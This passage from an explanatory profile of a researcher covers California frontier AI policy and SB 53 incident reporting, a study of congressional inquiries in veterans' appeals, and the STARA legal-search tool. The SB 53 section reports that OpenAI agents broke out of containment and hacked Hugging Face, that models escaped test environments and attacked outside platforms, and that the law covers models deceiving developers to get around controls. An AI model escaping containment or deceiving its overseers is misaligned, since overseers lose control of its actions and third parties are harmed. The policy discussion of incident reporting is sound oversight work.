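Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, in September 2024. That month he also asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, for advice. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report lists Gailmard among 13 members of a writing and editing group. Members' contributions varied and included drafting, editing and analyzing feedback, so the listing doesn't show that she wrote any particular chapter. Spence was also in the writing and editing group, and Ho was a senior adviser.

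The report is based on the principle of "trust but verify." The state would rely on developers' expertise and require them to publish information about their models and safety practices. Independent evaluators would check the companies' claims, and the law would protect employees who exposed wrongdoing. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill.

The seventh of their eight principles concerns adverse events. Even perfect safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so the government needs a way to learn about harms after release and find out whether its existing powers can deal with them. The detailed advice closely resembles that in Gailmard's brief and conference paper. The government should define events narrowly at first, require developers to report them, let users report voluntarily, and share the results with agencies that know the field.

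Her brief is harder to reconcile with one suggestion from Bommasani and colleagues, who would consider exempting a developer from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This might encourage testing, but the brief argues that testing cannot find the most serious problems. The exemption would lose reports of failures that even careful developers did not foresee.

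The two documents also give different impressions of the cost. According to the brief, reporting systems do not necessarily require massive new spending. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to be cheaper than other forms of regulation, but they cite an estimate that CISA will need billions of dollars over ten years to run and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They think the benefits will probably far exceed the cost, and they may be right. A reporting system for AI that covers only a few developers should be much cheaper, but it would still need staff to investigate the reports.

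### SB 53 and its first year

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. There is good evidence that the report influenced it. Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that the bill's new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations. An analysis by the California Legislature described the bill as an attempt to implement those recommendations, and a committee of the California State Assembly later added more of them to the bill. The act cites the report, and one of the act's findings, that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI, repeats the report's seventh principle almost word for word. None of this shows what Gailmard personally contributed.

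California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents.

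The definition of an incident is very narrow. It covers a developer losing control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

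In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, thought Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company had asked the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards.

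Gailmard had advised starting narrow, but her proposal was still broader than SB 53, so the episode doesn't show that her advice failed. She included security breaches and malicious behavior among the first events that developers should have to report, and the Hugging Face hack seems to qualify as at least one of these. Her proposal also had a voluntary tier for lesser harms. SB 53 has nothing like aviation's channel for near misses, because members of the public may report only the critical incidents that developers must report.

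SB 53 departs from her advice in other ways. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, which gives companies some privacy, but its reporting rules offer no immunity for honest reports. It also makes the narrow definition of an incident hard to correct. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it need not do so for the definition of an incident. Gailmard and colleagues had wanted agencies to have the authority to revise that definition.

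New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on frontier models that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) regard the act as a critical first step, but they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Scott Singer and Cuéllar worked on both this report and the one for Newsom, so its assessment is not independent.

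On 18 November 2026, California's government recommended strengthening its AI safety framework with broader incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. Gailmard was not among the four outside experts it named as advisers.

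These recommendations are not yet law. Their timing partly supports her view that governments should learn from incidents and then regulate, since California is proposing stricter rules after seeing what went wrong. But the Hugging Face hack became known even though SB 53 did not require anyone to report it, and the state's first anonymized summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. Until then, the public has little way to judge how much the state has learned from the reporting system.

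## Research on Congress and the law, 2025–2026

In 2025 Gailmard also published two studies of government that had little to do with regulating AI. One, on veterans' benefits, examined control over agencies, the subject of her dissertation, but used case records instead of formal models. The other introduced a system that uses a language model to search whole legal codes.

### How a veteran's appeal works

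In agency adjudication, a government agency rather than a court decides individual cases. A veteran who claims disability pay first gets a decision from one of the Department of Veterans Affairs' 56 regional offices. A veteran who disagrees files a notice saying so, the office explains its decision in writing, and the case can then go to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A judge there usually looks at the evidence afresh and allows, denies or remands each issue. A remand sends the issue back to the regional office for more work, so the veteran may have to wait and appeal again.

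The average wait at the Board grew from 345 days in fiscal year 1991 to 735 days in 2023 for appeals under the older procedures. The Board must generally take cases in order, but since 1994 it has been able to move a case up its docket for serious illness, severe financial hardship or another sufficient reason, such as the appellant being 75 or older.

Members of Congress cannot order the Board to do anything. Usually a caseworker on the member's staff, with the veteran's signed permission, writes to ask about the case or to press for a faster or more favorable decision. In 1983, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw suspected that such inquiries mostly took up agencies' time and let politicians claim credit. According to a 2024 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, an inquiry does not move a case to the front of the line.

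### What happened when members intervened

Gailmard, Ho and Krass (2025) tested that belief in *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication*, using Board records they obtained through Freedom of Information Act requests. They studied 1,947,007 appeals that veterans or their families began between 2003 and 2017. Congressional offices made 79,032 inquiries about 45,266 of these appeals.

Members intervened in about 3,250 appeals a year, just over 2% of the total and nearly as many as the roughly 3,560 that veterans took from the Board to court each year. The appellants they helped were about a year and a half older than the others, and 12% had an attorney, compared with 7% of the rest. But they came from poorer districts, with a median income of about $47,700 compared with $52,500, so the help did not go only to the privileged.

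Gailmard and colleagues found no link between how much casework members of Congress do for veterans and how much they do for them in legislation. Such a link might be expected if casework is, as political scientists have described it, a "fire alarm" that alerts Congress to agencies that need fixing. In the Congress that began in 2009, the median district had 12.5 inquiries among those whose representative had an A or A+ from a veterans' advocacy group, compared with 13 among the rest. This comparison is rough because the records do not show which member sent each inquiry, and some must have come from senators.

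The Board advanced nearly 25% of the appeals that drew an inquiry and only 3.8% of the others. Most of that gap is misleading, because the first inquiry arrived almost four years into an appeal on average, and the Board is more likely to advance older cases anyway. Gailmard and colleagues therefore paired each appeal that drew an inquiry, where possible, with a similar one that did not. The two appellants had to match on age, sex, period of service, regional office, type of representative and other characteristics, and to have appealed within a month of each other. The comparison case also had to be still undecided on the day the first inquiry arrived.

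This produced 5,245 pairs. The Board advanced 12.4% of the appeals with an inquiry and 6.6% of those without. Appeals with an inquiry reached a decision about 158 days sooner. The Board allowed or remanded at least one issue in 68.6% of appeals with an inquiry, compared with 63.2% of the others. A remand has both benefits and drawbacks, but the difference remains when counting only issues allowed outright (27.1% with an inquiry and 23.8% without).

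Extra advancements can't explain most of the time saved. An inquiry raised the chance of advancement by 5.8 percentage points, so each additional advancement would have had to save about 2,700 days, more than seven years, to cut the average wait by 158 days. A Board employee told the researchers in an interview that an inquiry makes staff check where a case is, and that they sometimes find it stuck in the wrong office. The paired cases may also have been less alike than they looked.

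### Information or influence

An inquiry might affect a case by giving the Board useful information, such as a veteran's age, or simply because it comes from Congress. Gailmard and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found no significant effect on advancement through better records of age, illness or hardship. Information seemed to matter more to the final decision. Cases with inquiries had more issues on file, which accounted for 23.7% of the estimated effect on the number of issues allowed.

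The researchers conclude that inquiries speed up cases without giving the Board comparable information. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that inquiries have an effect, because a statistically insignificant result does not rule out an effect, the researchers never saw the letters, and the database does not show when staff recorded a veteran's age or hardship. Committee membership provides some further evidence of influence. Among appeals with an inquiry, the Board advanced 15.1% of those from districts whose representative sat on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, which oversees the department, and 12% of the rest.

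The main limitation, which Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge, is that veterans who contact Congress may differ from other veterans in ways the records do not show. If so, the inquiries might even have no effect. The researchers doubt that congressional offices select the strongest claims, since caseworkers deal with many agencies and can judge a case only superficially. That is reasonable, but veterans also select themselves, and a persistent veteran may both write to Congress and send the Board better evidence. The pairs also cover fewer than one in eight of the appeals that drew an inquiry, and the records predate the new appeals procedures of 2019. Other agencies may respond differently.

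If the effect is real, it comes partly from delaying other veterans' cases, because the Board has a limited number of judges. Gailmard and colleagues want agencies to put every congressional contact on the record and tell the public what an inquiry can achieve. They also want clearer ethics rules against favoring constituents for their politics or background. Above all, they want agencies to treat inquiries as signs of faults in their own procedures. For example, older veterans should not need a member of Congress to point out their age, but the Board did not automatically flag appellants aged 75 or over until about 2018.

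The researchers consider replacing casework with a public advocate inside the executive branch, but they do not expect Congress to give casework up. They also accept that restricting inquiries could make agencies perform worse in the short run. If publicity led every veteran's representative to write to the Board, an inquiry would no longer move anyone up the line. The researchers would probably not mind, since they expect a flood of requests to make casework less attractive to politicians.

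### Searching a legal code with STARA

Governments often do not know what their own laws require. In 1982 the Justice Department began counting federal crimes, but after two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000. The US Code, which collects federal statutes, now has about 33 million words. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) presented the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which compiles every provision on a given subject. The paper credits Gailmard and her RegLab colleague Faiz Surani with equal contributions, ahead of four other authors.

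In November 2024, San Francisco voters told the city to review its many commissions, but nobody had a complete list. RegLab worked with the City Attorney's office to compile one from the municipal code and 15,833 city resolutions, about 16 million words in all.

STARA first splits a legal code into passages of around 1,000 words and adds the context each one needs. Statutes often break a sentence into a long list or define a term many pages away. For example, one item in the US Code mentions only cost savings from moving agencies and staff to "the Corporation." STARA attaches the opening of the sentence, which shows the item belongs to a plan the President had to send to Congress. It also attaches the definition of the Corporation, a federal body that finances development abroad.

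The user then describes what to look for. San Francisco officials wanted to find every board, committee, task force or similar body that a law or formal action had created, with a few exceptions such as the Board of Supervisors. A language model turns the description into detailed criteria, and a keyword filter picks out the passages worth checking. A model then applies the criteria to each passage and marks it as relevant or not, with an explanation. The user gets a report of the results and has to remove duplicates.

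The San Francisco search took 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing. It found all 111 commissions already known to fit the definition and 33 more. Surani and colleagues estimated that the same search by hand would take 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000. The comparison slightly overstates STARA's savings, since the $0.86 does not include the time people spend checking the results.

### How accurate it is

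Surani and colleagues tested STARA against three lists that people had compiled. Precision is the share of its results that are relevant, and recall is the share of the known items it finds.

| Search | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of the US Code defining crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
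| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The recall figures depend on lists known to be incomplete. People often compile such lists with keywords, and STARA's filter uses keywords too, so both may miss the same provisions. The precision figures come from hand checks of 50 results per search. An error rate of 2% among 1,983 criminal provisions would mean about 40 mistakes. If the older list is sound, nearly all of them would be among the 514 new finds, so about 8% of the new finds would be wrong, compared with 2% overall.

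Adding context made a large difference. Without STARA's improvements, the language model found 99% of the known crimes, but only 58% of the provisions it flagged were crimes, probably because civil penalties look much like criminal ones. The full system described the offense, its severity and the penalty completely and correctly in only 76% of the sampled provisions, so a lawyer would have to read the statute before relying on the summary.

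The commercial systems did far worse than STARA on the same task in 2025. Google's Gemini Deep Research found 282 provisions, the AI survey tool from the legal publisher Westlaw found 113, and OpenAI's Deep Research found 84. Westlaw's tool also listed 121 provisions that do not exist. Google's and OpenAI's products gather some sources and summarize them, while STARA checks a code passage by passage, so its advantage in making exhaustive lists is unsurprising.

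*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Ho but not Gailmard, tested STARA on a harder task. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile. STARA answered 83% correctly, compared with 64% for the Lexis+ AI survey tool and 58% for Westlaw's. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. STARA's mistakes included confusing related legal concepts, misreading exceptions and failing to retrieve the right provision.

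Some of STARA's apparent mistakes were actually errors by the lawyers. The official tables listed ten states with laws that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits. STARA found nine of them and five more that the lawyers had missed, including active programs in Maryland and Vermont. After Afane and colleagues corrected for such omissions, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. They did not recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so the fair comparison with those tools still uses STARA's uncorrected score of 83%.

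### Clearing "policy sludge"

*Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), a brief from HAI and RegLab, defines policy sludge as outdated or cumbersome legal requirements that make it harder for government to adapt. Its main example is the reports that San Francisco's laws require officials to write. STARA helped find 528 of them. The number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce had grown by 10%.

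The City Attorney's office then asked departments which reports still served a purpose. This led to a 351-page proposal to delete or consolidate 36% of the requirements that the city could amend. One of them required the director of public works to report every two years on newspaper racks. City Attorney David Chiu said the city would probably never have attempted the project without STARA. The list of commissions also informed the task force that voters had created to streamline them.

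People still have to decide whether a requirement found by a search is sludge, which is harder when the requirement is for a report used to oversee an agency. Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 reports to Congress that federal agencies must make public and found only 42 of them on the government's official website. Some of the reports are probably useless. The Federal Reserve still reports every year on a dollar-coin program, although the government stopped making the coins for circulation in 2012 and the Fed has repeatedly asked Congress to end the requirement. But an agency may also fail to publish a report because it is embarrassing, and deleting that requirement would weaken the oversight that Gailmard studies. Consulting departments, as San Francisco did, is a good way to identify wasted work, but departments are not neutral judges of reports used to oversee them.

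STARA now covers the US Code, federal regulations and the statutes of all 50 states, though policymakers and researchers must ask the lab for access, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In July 2026 the lab announced that it had worked with New York, California and Maryland to start removing such provisions from their laws, but the announcement gave no results and did not name STARA. Ho wrote about the lab's work on policy sludge in the *Washington Post* in August.

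Neither of these news items mentions Gailmard. Her documented contributions are to the 2025 paper and brief, and her Stanford University profile listed no 2026 publications as of late November.
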